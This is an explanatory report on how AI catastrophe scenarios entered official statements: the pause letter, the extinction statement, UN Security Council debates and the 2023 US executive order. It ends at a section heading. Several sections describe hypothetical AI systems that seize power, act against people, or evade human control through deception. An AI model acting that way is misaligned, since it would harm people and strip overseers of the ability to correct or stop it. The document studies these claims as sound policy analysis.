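# How AI catastrophe scenarios entered official government statements and declarations

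## What official catastrophe claims are and how to judge them

An AI catastrophe scenario is an account of how artificial intelligence could cause mass death or damage on a comparable scale. Philosophers, computer scientists and campaigners circulated such accounts for years before governments took them up. Since 2023, governments have included them in summit declarations, United Nations debates, national strategies and laws. Three scenarios recur: AI helps somebody make a biological weapon, people lose the ability to direct or stop an AI system, and AI takes part in the decision to use nuclear weapons.

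A scenario claim states that AI could cause a particular kind of large-scale harm, which commits a politician to much more than a remark that AI carries risks. Such claims usually concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and they tend to confuse catastrophic risk with existential risk. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, defines catastrophic risk as the risk of widespread and significant harm, for instance several million deaths, and existential risk as a threat to humanity's long-term potential. An event that killed five million people would be catastrophic but not existential, because humanity would recover from it. Some laws set a far lower threshold for "catastrophic" than Chin does.

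### The texts and their legal weight

In diplomacy, a "declaration" is usually not meant as law. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, states often choose the word deliberately to show that they are stating aspirations and not accepting obligations. Some declarations are binding, such as the 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong between Britain and China, which is a treaty. The AI summit declarations are not binding. The Department of Justice Canada says that non-binding texts may have "political or moral force", which in practice means that a government that ignores one risks embarrassment but not a lawsuit.

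A speech in the UN Security Council doesn't bind anyone, including the country whose ambassador gives it. The Council can impose duties on all UN members, but only through resolutions. A national strategy is a little closer to action because ministries use it to plan and spend, but the government that wrote it can change it whenever it wants.

An American executive order can have the force of law. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, a guide for the US Congress, explains that the order must rest on the president's constitutional powers or on powers delegated by Congress, and that a later president can generally revoke it. A statute lasts until the legislature changes it, and usually carries penalties. European Union laws open with recitals, paragraphs giving the legislators' reasons. Recitals create no duties, but judges consult them when an article is unclear, so a catastrophe scenario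 in a recital can affect how a court interprets the law's duties.

### Three scenarios as causal chains

In the biological scenario, a person who wants to cause mass harm uses AI to make up for skills they lack. In Chin's version, a developer releases a biological design tool, an AI model for engineering biological molecules or organisms. A malicious actor uses it to help design, produce and release a biological agent, killing large numbers of people. A chatbot can also help by explaining procedures. The risk depends on uplift, meaning how much more capable of harm the person is with the AI system than without it. The evidence Chin reviewed in September 2025 was mixed. One study found no support for the view that publicly available chatbots significantly raise the danger, and another found that recent models could give motivated people significant guidance. Chin compares the scenario to the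 anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people and infected 17 others. Investigators concluded that the sender already knew how to grow and dry highly purified spores and had sophisticated equipment. The fear is that AI could give those skills to people who lack them. Official texts often widen the scenario to CBRN, short for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or materials.

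Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system, and the phrase covers two quite different chains of events. In the sudden version, AI systems improve very fast, perhaps by improving themselves, until one far exceeds human ability while pursuing goals that its makers did not intend. It gathers power and resources, because these help with almost any goal, and uses them against people who stand in its way. The argument draws on the ideas that high intelligence is compatible with nearly any goal and that systems with very different goals would all seek power. Chin points out that proponents tend to present disaster as the default outcome and seldom describe the physical steps, which Chin had to borrow from a work of fiction in which an AI creates bioweapons and builds drones. In the gradual version, employers replace people with AI because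 it does the work well, displaced workers can no longer earn a living, and humans lose their say over how society runs, even though no AI system turns against them.

In the nuclear scenario, a nuclear-armed state builds AI, which need not be superhuman, into the systems that detect an attack, assess it or advise commanders. The software misreads its data, or an enemy deceives it. Leaders with minutes to decide trust the output and launch, or the launch goes ahead without waiting for them, and the other side retaliates. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. Human control of nuclear use, the principle that a person and not a machine decides whether to use a nuclear weapon, is meant to keep someone in Petrov's position. Chin models a related danger, in which a race to develop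 AI raises tension between states until a minor trigger starts a war. Rules about nuclear command would do little to prevent such a war, because the AI need not be connected to the weapons.

### Five questions about precision

Official references to these chains range from a two-word phrase to a worked-out paragraph. Five questions help to tell them apart.

1. *Does the claim name a mechanism?* That is, does it give the steps from an AI ability to the harm? "AI could be catastrophic" has none. "AI could help an amateur grow a pathogen" has one.
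2. *Does it name an actor?* The remedy depends on the answer. Identity checks on customers may stop a terrorist and will do nothing about a model that escapes its developer's control.
3. *Does it name a threshold?* This can be a size of harm, such as a number of deaths, or a capability threshold, a stated level of model ability at which extra safeguards or duties apply.
4. *Does it name a likelihood or a date?* Even a rough range lets a government weigh the danger against others.
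5. *Does it name a source?* A laboratory test, a published study, an intelligence assessment and the opinion of a well-known scientist are all sources, of very unequal strength.

Precision doesn't make a claim true, but it matters because officials can check a precise claim later and draft a rule from it. The question of likelihood matters most when the harm is extinction. *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), by the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, describes a scenario whose stakes dwarf "the significance of all other problems". With stakes that large, even a tiny probability might justify putting every other concern second, but readers can't judge whether it does if the claim gives no probability.

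### Early briefings and the pause letter

UN delegates heard the loss-of-control scenario eight years before the first AI summit. On 7 October 2015, Georgia's mission and the UN Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI) held an event in New York on national plans against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) dangers, with 130 participants from more than 65 countries. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, recorded that its director, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, led a briefing on AI there with the physicist Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. UNICRI's *CBRN National Action Plans* (2015) links AI to mass-casualty weapons through the possibility that terrorists might want autonomous systems to deliver the material, a much narrower concern than Bostrom's. Gizmodo Australia reported that he told delegates about the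 "control problem", the unsolved question of how to keep a superintelligent system in check, and warned that the first solutions that come to mind fail on closer examination. The Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom sets out threats from future technologies at UN meeting* (2015) quotes his view that the biggest existential risks are all man-made.

Bostrom asked for research and for cooperation between safety specialists and AI developers, which governments could welcome without taking a position. More briefings followed. UNICRI's *Emerging Technologies and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2015) describes one in The Hague that November for the states party to that treaty, and slides by UNICRI (2016) list another at the General Assembly in October 2016, this time with a speaker from industry. The institute then set up a centre on AI and robotics in The Hague. The subject remained marginal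 in national policy, although Britain's 2021 AI strategy mentioned it briefly.

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The letter raised catastrophe as a question: "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" It set a clear threshold for the pause, but did not state at what level of ability the danger would begin or how likely it was. A footnote cited twelve works, including Bostrom's book on superintelligence and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a critical paper on large language models. Emily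 Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors on that paper publicly objected to the letter.

The laboratories did not pause. Twelve members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act replied to the pause letter in *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023), which MLex's *EU lawmakers call for international rules on 'very powerful' AI systems* (2023) dates to 17 April. They agreed with what they took as the letter's core message, that powerful AI needed significant political attention, but distanced themselves from its "more alarmist statements" and did not adopt its catastrophe scenario. They promised rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other products run, and asked the presidents of the European Commission and the United States to convene a global summit.

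### The extinction statement, question by question

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a 22-word statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." Malay Mail (2023) reported more than 350 signatories at launch. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whom Britain's prime minister had met six days earlier. These executives were not among the prominent signatories of the pause letter, though Bengio signed both. The new statement was easier to sign because it contained no demands on companies. The Irish Examiner's *Artificial intelligence poses 'extinction' risk, top AI CEOs and experts warn* noted that its release coincided with a meeting in Sweden where American and European politicians expected to discuss regulating AI.

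The sentence does not specify how AI would cause extinction. "Extinction from AI" could refer to a pathogen designed with AI, a system beyond human control or a nuclear exchange after a computer's false alarm. The sentence also does not identify who would cause the danger or who should reduce it. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisation's director, Dan Hendrycks, assigned the task of reducing it to the AI industry and governments around the world, which is only slightly more specific.

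The sentence sets an exact threshold for harm, which is extinction, but no threshold for AI ability. The press release refers only to "advanced, future AI systems".

The statement also gives no likelihood or date, and the comparison with nuclear war can make that easy to miss. The signatories said that societies should work on the danger from AI as they work on dangers such as nuclear war. But the press release's headline, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", is easily read as a comparison of the dangers themselves. The release's only statistic on the danger came from an opinion poll, in which 61 percent of Americans said they believed that AI threatens humanity's future.

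Of the five answers, the one about source is the strongest. The Center for AI Safety published the names of the statement's signatories and confirmed them by email or personal contact. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. But the statement cites no study, so it relies entirely on the signatories' standing.

The Center for AI Safety deliberately kept its *Statement on AI Risk* short. In the preamble, the organisers explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to make it common knowledge how many experts shared that concern. Naming a mechanism would have lost the support of people who feared a different one. A more principled defence of leaving out the steps is that nobody could foresee the exact moves of a system far more capable than its human opponents, just as a beginner can be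 quite sure that a chess master will win without foreseeing how. That defence applies only to a sudden loss of control, and not to risks such as engineered pandemics, where the steps can be described. It also assumes a superhuman system, and whether one will arrive is disputed.

### From the statement to von der Leyen's speech

Three and a half months later, on 13 September, Ursula von der Leyen (2023), president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, quoted the extinction statement word for word to the European Parliament in *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*. She introduced it as an example of "very real threats" and credited it to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts", without naming the Center for AI Safety or any signatory. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had already raised catastrophic AI risks in the Security Council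 in July.

Her quotation, like the original, gave no mechanism, actor or threshold, and it was vaguer about the source. She went further than the signatories on likelihood, since "very real" is an assessment, though she gave no number. The Commission had no settled view to support that assessment. In the BBC's *Discrimination bigger concern from AI than human extinction, says EU*, a June 2023 interview, its executive vice-president Margrethe Vestager had allowed that a risk of extinction may exist but thought the likelihood "quite small", and considered discrimination by AI systems more pressing. Vestager gave no figure or study either.

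A Commission post on social media stated that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, without mentioning the experts behind the claim. Felienne, a columnist for the Dutch radio station BNR, reproduced the post in *The robots are coming…* and objected that nobody had offered a realistic account of how AI would exterminate humanity. Climate campaigners, by contrast, back their warnings with data, and virologists had long described how a virus could pass from animals to people and start a pandemic. Felienne also doubted the experts as forecasters, recalling Hinton's prediction in 2016 that AI would make radiologists redundant within five years. That is a fair reason not to trust a prediction just because of who makes it, and the statement offered little other support. It is weaker evidence that the danger is small, because a forecaster who was wrong about radiologists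 may still be right about something else.

Von der Leyen attached three policies to the warning. One was quick adoption of the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021, two years before the extinction statement. Another opened Europe's supercomputers to AI start-ups to speed up development. Only the third, an international panel on AI's risks and benefits modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, could have supplied the mechanism and likelihood that the warning lacked. At the Bletchley Park AI summit on 2 November, she told the other leaders that she did not know how close machines that can reason were, adding that some people said five years and others disagreed (von der Leyen, 2023, *Remarks of President von der Leyen*).

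## The UN Security Council debates of 2023 to 2025

The UN Security Council held its first formal meeting on artificial intelligence on 18 July 2023, three and a half months before the Bletchley Park summit. It met on the subject again in December 2024 and September 2025. Governments gave speeches at all three meetings but did not vote.

### How Britain set up the first meeting

The Council's presidency rotates monthly, and the member holding it can devote a meeting to a subject of its choice. Britain held it in July 2023 and chose AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a briefing by Security Council Report, a non-profit that follows the Council's work, calls the meeting one of the presidency's "signature events". Before the meeting, James Kariuki, Britain's deputy ambassador, said in PassBlue's *The UK Is Angling for Global Oversight of AI Through the UN* (2023) that he wanted the discussion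 to cover opportunities as well as risks, and how "inclusive international cooperation" could promote safe use.

Britain also wrote the concept note, which the presidency uses to frame the discussion. The covering letter, the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative* (2023), gives the theme as AI's "opportunities and risks for international peace and security". Other members don't have to agree with a concept note, and Russia attacked this one. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, chaired the meeting and used his speech to promote the AI safety summit Britain was planning for that autumn.

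Rule 39 of the Council's procedure lets it invite people it considers competent to inform it. In practice the presidency proposes the experts and the other members seldom object; none did at the 2025 meeting. No scientific body vets the names, so the expert opinion that ambassadors hear on AI depends heavily on who holds the presidency that month. Britain, as president, picked Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The experts the United States and South Korea chose later gave quite different impressions of the danger.

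### The warnings of July 2023

Secretary-General Guterres spoke first. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) called the interaction of AI with nuclear weapons and biotechnology "deeply alarming". He based his gravest claim on the word of generative AI's "creators themselves", who he said had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". He named none of them, but he probably meant the company heads who had signed the extinction statement seven weeks earlier. He also said that AI's designers had "no idea" where their breakthrough might lead, which did not help governments judge how likely the worst outcome was.

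Guterres asked for a new UN body and offered three models: the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites; the UN's civil aviation agency; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. He acknowledged a weakness in the nuclear comparison, since AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world "leaving very little trace", which would make inspection much harder. He also urged states to agree that human control of nuclear weapons should never be withdrawn.

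Leaders of Clark's company had signed the extinction statement, but he did not mention extinction. In the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), he discussed biological weapons in one sentence, saying that an AI system that helps people understand biology may also be one that people can use to make biological weapons. He offered this as an example of misuse and did not cite an experiment, specify a type of attacker or estimate how much AI would help one. He spent longer on unpredictability, comparing AI developers to people who build engines without understanding combustion.

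Clark's argument was mostly about testing. He said there were no standards or even best practices for testing frontier systems for misuse or safety flaws, so companies knew far more than the governments that dealt with them. He predicted that any approach that began with "grand policy ideas" and lacked supporting measurements would fail. Such tests could have shown whether his sentence about biology was true of any existing model. Testing also suited a developer better than the moratorium demanded in the pause letter, although Clark did tell the Council that governments should not leave AI to companies alone.

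The starkest claim came from Zeng, who said he was giving a personal view. He said both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction, because people had found no protection against AI that exploits human weaknesses, but he gave no probability. In the long term, he said, nobody had given a superintelligence a practical reason to protect humankind, and finding one might take decades. This is a version of the sudden loss of control, with the exploitation of weaknesses such as distrust as a partial explanation of how it could happen. He also said existing systems only seem intelligent and have no real understanding, so in his account the near-term danger comes from people trusting them with decisions. The Council has not set up the working group on AI that he proposed.

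### What the member states said

Three of the fifteen members warned that AI could help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Cleverly said that AI could aid states and other groups in their "reckless quest" for such weapons. Albania listed the design of advanced biological weapons among possible misuses. Brazil's ambassador was the most specific, citing news reports that AI-assisted systems could develop new poisonous compounds "in a matter of hours" and design new pathogens, but he did not identify the reports.

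Only Brazil and Ecuador warned against linking AI to nuclear weapons. All five permanent members have nuclear arsenals, and none of them told the Council who or what should decide on a launch.

On loss of control, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, wanted to stop AI from "running away from us like a wild horse" and to make sure that people could "press the pause button at critical moments". The second phrase is close to a requirement that engineers could test. Ecuador mentioned alignment, which it described as ensuring that AI serves people and does not destroy them. Mozambique's deputy foreign minister went furthest, saying that AI models had become "self-programming machines" that improved themselves in a continuous loop. In 2023 this was a forecast, though he presented it as a fact. He sensibly proposed that states negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor AI only if credible evidence emerged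 that it posed an existential risk.

The United States and France named none of the three scenarios. The American representative spoke of disinformation, bias, cyberattacks and human rights abuses, and the French ambassador spoke of cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and information warfare. The United Kingdom, which had convened the meeting, thus had little support from its two closest allies among the permanent members when it spoke of weapons of mass destruction.

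Russia doubted that the Council should discuss AI. Its representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy, said that the British concept note offered no concrete argument for a link between AI and international security. He wanted specialists to establish the nature and scale of the risks first, which he expected to take years, and he opposed any supranational oversight body. He also read out a chatbot's answer when asked whether AI threatened peace. The answer listed cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation as threats, but he presented it as agreeing with him. His point about evidence was stronger, since nobody at the meeting had presented any measurements.

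Brazil also had reservations about the forum, but for different reasons. It thought the General Assembly, where all 193 UN members sit, was better suited to a long discussion, and it warned against treating a mainly civilian technology as a security matter. Ghana made a similar point. Brazil still took the danger seriously, as it had just given the most detailed warning about pathogens.

### December 2024: a sceptic briefs the Council

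Seventeen months later, during the United States' presidency, Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired the second meeting. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the questions in the American concept note, including how states could reduce AI's risks while avoiding a patchwork of rules that would hamper innovation. The invited experts were Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Meta, and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University.

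LeCun contradicted the warnings of 2023. According to the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024), he said that there was "no evidence that current forms of AI present any existential risk", or even a much greater threat than search engines and textbooks. He argued that existing systems did not understand the physical world, had no lasting memory and could not really reason or plan. Those limits could support a claim only about the present, and LeCun himself expected dramatic progress within a decade. He also said that future superintelligent systems would "do our bidding and remain under our control", because guardrails would shape their behaviour much as laws shape people's. He offered no more evidence for that than Zeng had for extinction. Like Clark, LeCun had a commercial interest. Meta distributes open models that anyone can download, and he asked governments not to let regulation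 hinder them.

Li named bias, disinformation and the misuse of autonomous systems as risks, and stressed how little researchers knew about their scale. She proposed a multinational research institute. No speaker at the meeting mentioned biological weapons by name. South Korea came closest, warning that AI in the hands of actors such as North Korea could worsen the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It also said that future threats could come from AI "being out of human control".

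The nuclear scenario drew more support. Blinken reported that Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed in November that only humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and China's ambassador confirmed this. Only Guterres and Zeng had supported that principle in 2023, but now two nuclear powers told the Council that they accepted it. Guterres, who had cited AI's creators in 2023, did not repeat the phrase about existential risks and concentrated on weapons. Russia again said that the Council was the wrong place to discuss AI.

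### September 2025: better sources and a divided chamber

South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired the third meeting on 24 September 2025, during the General Assembly's annual gathering of world leaders. It was an open debate, so states outside the Council could also speak. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records more practical questions than at the earlier meetings. South Korea asked members which risks from misuse were most immediate and how the Council could address them with its existing powers.

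One expert was Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement. This time he could cite evidence from the International AI Safety Report, which more than a hundred experts had prepared under his chairmanship with a mandate from thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. In the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript, he draws three risks from the report: the concentration of power in a few companies or countries; malicious use, including AI that lowers the barriers to developing chemical and biological weapons; and misaligned systems that people can no longer control.

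Bengio also told the Council that, if trends continued, some AI systems could surpass most humans at most cognitive tasks in as little as five years, or perhaps ten. He said researchers did not know how to make even existing systems follow instructions reliably, and that more capable ones might operate irreversibly beyond anyone's control. He told governments to plan for such outcomes "even if their probability is small". This was franker about likelihood than anything the Council had heard in 2023, though he gave no figure. He asked for research into ways of verifying international agreements, as states had done for nuclear arms.

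The other expert, Yejin Choi of Stanford University, talked about who gets to build AI. Mishra, in *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council*, quotes her complaint that concentration in a few hands would "leave the rest of the world waiting at the door". Many delegations from poorer countries shared that worry and spent more time on it than on any catastrophe scenario.

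Guterres dropped the language of existential risk here too, and presented the weapons scenario as a rule that AI must never lower barriers to acquiring or using prohibited weapons. Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, still spoke of "ultra novel chemical and biological weapons" that were "ultra accessible to malign actors", and said that superintelligence was on the horizon. He cited no test of either claim, though in the same speech he praised the institute Britain had set up to run such tests.

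Pakistan's defence minister offered the most concrete version of the nuclear scenario. He argued that AI shortens the time for decisions and leaves less room for diplomacy. As an example, he said that in that year's conflict between Pakistan and India, one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions and nuclear-capable missiles against another. Pakistan was a party to that conflict, and his example does not show that AI had any part in a nuclear decision. But he described how a crisis between nuclear states could speed up, which most speakers had left out. He asked for communication between states on how AI and nuclear weapons intersect.

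Governments other than Pakistan's added little to the discussion of loss of control. Lee compared AI to a tiger cub, an image he borrowed from Geoffrey Hinton, and said that if AI escaped human control it would bring a "dystopian future" of disinformation, terrorism and cyberattacks. Those are mostly harms that people would cause by using AI. China repeated that AI must remain under human control and called the Council's role "indispensable". France concentrated on disinformation and autonomous weapons, as it had in 2023.

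The largest change came from the United States. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, listed "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations that he said endangered progress. He also rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. Russia had found the link between AI and security "somewhat artificial" in 2023. It still objected to the Council as a forum for discussing AI, but now said that a race to develop AI without matching work on safety could, like the arms race, pose an existential risk to humanity.

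### No resolution, but two new UN bodies

The Council has adopted no resolution on any of the three scenarios. Its closest step to a formal outcome is a presidential statement of October 2024, drafted by Switzerland, in which members promised to consider scientific advances more systematically. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes members as divided over whether the Council should address AI at all. In September 2025 Morocco, which had no seat on the Council, suggested resolution 1540 of 2004 as a model for binding action. That resolution obliges all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar resolution could cover AI capabilities that help such groups, but any permanent member could veto it.

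*Aware but Unwired*, a 2026 assessment from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, finds that the Council still has no structured access to technical expertise on AI. It doubts that the permanent members would agree to a dedicated body, and notes that the Council's most recent discussion, in September 2026, was informal and about practical uses. It does see some value in the speeches, because phrases such as "meaningful human control", if states repeat them often enough, may help to form customary international law, which binds states without a treaty. That is plausible for human control of weapons, which many governments endorse in similar words. It is much less plausible for loss of control over AI in general, where governments have not agreed on a rule and the United States disputes the danger.

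The General Assembly, rather than the Security Council, created the new institutions. In September 2024 the advisory body that Guterres had promised in July 2023 recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue but not, for the time being, an agency with powers of inspection. Governments accepted both proposals that month in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement attached to a wider UN declaration, the Pact for the Future. On 26 August 2025 the Assembly settled the details in resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. It reports every year to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which meets alternately in Geneva and New York.

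Governments thus chose the climate panel from the three models Guterres had offered, as von der Leyen had also recommended. The new panel can assess evidence about biological weapons or loss of control, but it can't enter a laboratory or order a company to stop. The advisory body left open the option of a stronger institution, able to monitor, verify and enforce, if the risks intensified. Both that institution and Mozambique's treaty would require more evidence of danger, and governments have not agreed how much would be enough.

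## Bioweapons in the US executive order of October 2023

Jack Clark of Anthropic spoke one sentence about AI and biological weapons to the UN Security Council in July 2023. A week later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a US Senate subcommittee several pages on the same danger. The scenario gained legal force at the end of October through the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which Joe Biden signed two days before the Bletchley Park summit opened. Much of the order deals with matters such as privacy, work visas and patents, but sections 3 and 4 describe the biological scenario far more precisely than any ambassador had.

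### A legal definition of a dangerous model

Biden's drafters tied the scenario to a type of software, the "dual-use foundation model". A model belongs to this type if its developers trained it on broad data, if it has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and if people can use it in many contexts. It must also show "high levels of performance", or be easy to modify so that it does, in tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The drafters gave three examples of such tasks:

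- "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" who want to design, make, obtain or use CBRN weapons;
- "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations" by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in many kinds of target;
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

Safeguards make no difference to the definition. A chatbot that refuses to discuss pathogens still counts if the ability is there underneath.

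Developers can't know before training whether a model will have such abilities, but they know how much computing they plan to use. The order therefore set interim reporting thresholds based on computing. Companies had to report any model that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations to train, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genetic code. They also had to report computing clusters able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would pass the general threshold in about twelve days and the biological one in about 17 minutes. The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) explained the order's new term, "dual-use foundation model", as a name for highly capable general-purpose models such as GPT-4. By outside estimates, training GPT-4 had taken only about a fifth of 10²⁶ operations, so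 the general threshold would apply to the next generation of models.

The thousandfold gap between the thresholds matches a distinction that *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) had drawn in June between language models and biological design tools. Language models could bring existing knowledge to many more people, while design tools, which need much less computing, could extend what trained scientists can do. The biological clause mentions only non-experts, so it fits chatbots, but the 10²³ threshold covers tools that few non-experts could operate. The paper left open whether the chatbots of 2023 were any more useful than a search engine for learning dangerous subjects, and researchers spent the next three years on that question.

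The clause describes how AI could contribute to an attack, and who it would help, more clearly than most of what the Security Council had heard. AI gives a non-expert a missing skill at some point between designing a weapon and using it. The reporting rules cover a slightly different group, because they require test results on biological weapons in the hands of "non-state actors". These include trained scientists such as the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters, who already had the skills that the non-experts in the clause lack.

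The order's computing thresholds are exact, but they measure a model's size rather than its danger. The order defines the degree of dangerous ability only with the word "substantially" and, unlike some later laws, sets no number of deaths. The thresholds also become outdated as training methods improve. Amodei told the senators that the efficiency of training algorithms roughly doubles every year. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would need about an eighth as many three years later, and would fall below the threshold unless the Commerce Department lowered it.

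The order gives no probability or date for an attack and cites no evidence that any model had lowered the barrier. Biden told officials to look for such evidence. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how AI could help people make CBRN weapons and to report to the president. The Defense Department had 120 days to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body. The Department of Energy had to build tests. Requiring companies to share information is a mild measure that a government can reasonably take on little evidence. But the drafters had already decided that biology deserved "a particular focus", and the arguments that persuaded them came from a small circle of people in the preceding months.

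### The classroom, the Senate and RAND

Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, raised the concern in Senate testimony on 8 March 2023. In June, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students without scientific training spent an hour finding out whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The chatbots suggested four possible pathogens and gave further advice, some of it for people without laboratory skills. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pandemic agents "widely accessible" as soon as anyone credibly identified them. This conclusion went well beyond what the exercise could support, because the students did not test the advice in a laboratory,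 and no group tried the same task with a search engine to show what the chatbots had added.

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) sorted the dangers of AI by how soon they might occur. Bias, privacy problems and misinformation were already present. Extinction was a distant possibility that "might sound like science fiction", although he had signed the statement about it. He asked the senators to concentrate on a danger two to three years away, large-scale destruction through the misuse of science, "particularly in the domain of biology". He also thought governments might best approach the distant risks by first dealing with nearer ones that "serve as practice", so biology appears in his testimony both as a danger in itself and as practice for dealing with loss of control.

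Amodei's evidence was a six-month study that Anthropic had carried out with biosecurity specialists. They found that AI could fill in, "incompletely and unreliably", some of the steps in weapon production that nobody can learn from Google or textbooks. He gave no numbers but offered senators private briefings, and said that officials who had already been briefed found the results "disquieting". The secrecy was reasonable because a detailed account could help an attacker, but it meant that nobody outside the briefings could check the claim.

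Amodei based the forecast on extrapolation. He said that the quantity of chips used to train a model was growing two to five times a year, that chip speed doubled every one to two years, and that algorithms became twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these rates imply growth of roughly six to twenty times a year. This is a strong argument that models would improve quickly, but a much weaker one about when they would master a particular step in biology, because nobody had measured how much computing each missing step required. Amodei warned of a "substantial risk" that AI would fill in all the missing pieces if companies and governments put no safeguards in place.

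The other witnesses at the hearing were Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). Senators of both parties expressed alarm about a biological attack (TRT World, *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI*, 2023). Amodei asked them to require testing of new models, with biology among the first subjects. The order did not go that far, since it required companies to report the results of any tests they ran but not to pass them.

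RAND helped turn the warning into policy. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked particularly on section 4 of the order. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), repeated this in a letter to Matheny and added that the order contained all six recommendations Jeff Alstott of RAND had made to another Senate committee in September 2023. A spokesperson described RAND's contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions.

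In The Debrief's account of a panel discussion, Alstott explained why biology served as the leading example. He said that the obstacles to biological weapons had historically been information and knowledge more than equipment, and that "AI could close the knowledge gap". The clause depends almost entirely on that assumption. If practical skill is the larger obstacle, a chatbot that supplies information lowers the barrier much less.

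### The money behind the warning

Critics noticed that several of these bodies shared a funder. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on the risks of advanced AI, according to Cruz. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) adds that the foundation gave $97 million between 2019 and 2021 to a research centre at Georgetown University. Matheny, the centre's founding director, then worked in Biden's White House, where he recruited Ben Buchanan from the centre to help with AI policy. Another Politico investigation, summarised by Lazzaro (2023) about two weeks before Biden signed the order, found that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of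 more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

Matheny also sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board. Cruz described him as a current member in September 2024, although VentureBeat had reported that his term would end on December 31, 2023. Cruz mainly argued that established AI companies were using friendly experts to obtain rules that would protect them from competitors. He also called the order a plan to control speech, which its text doesn't support. The reporting rules in section 4.2 cover security and test results on matters such as weapons, hacking and self-replication, and don't restrict what a model may write.

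RAND states in its publications that donors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations". Its spokesperson told Fox News Digital that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed the law and ethics rules, and that he had "answered only to President Biden" and senior White House staff. He noted that Donald Trump had used the same hiring law to bring in AI experts. The newspaper acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them.

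None of this shows that money altered a finding. RAND's first experiment on the subject, published three months after the order, weakened the claim its staff had helped put in the order. The ties matter more because they make the agreement among Matheny, Amodei and the White House officials weaker confirmation than it would be from separate authorities. Amodei cited Matheny, Matheny had a seat on Anthropic's trust, and the same foundation supported much of the research.

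### Two null results and a difficult exam

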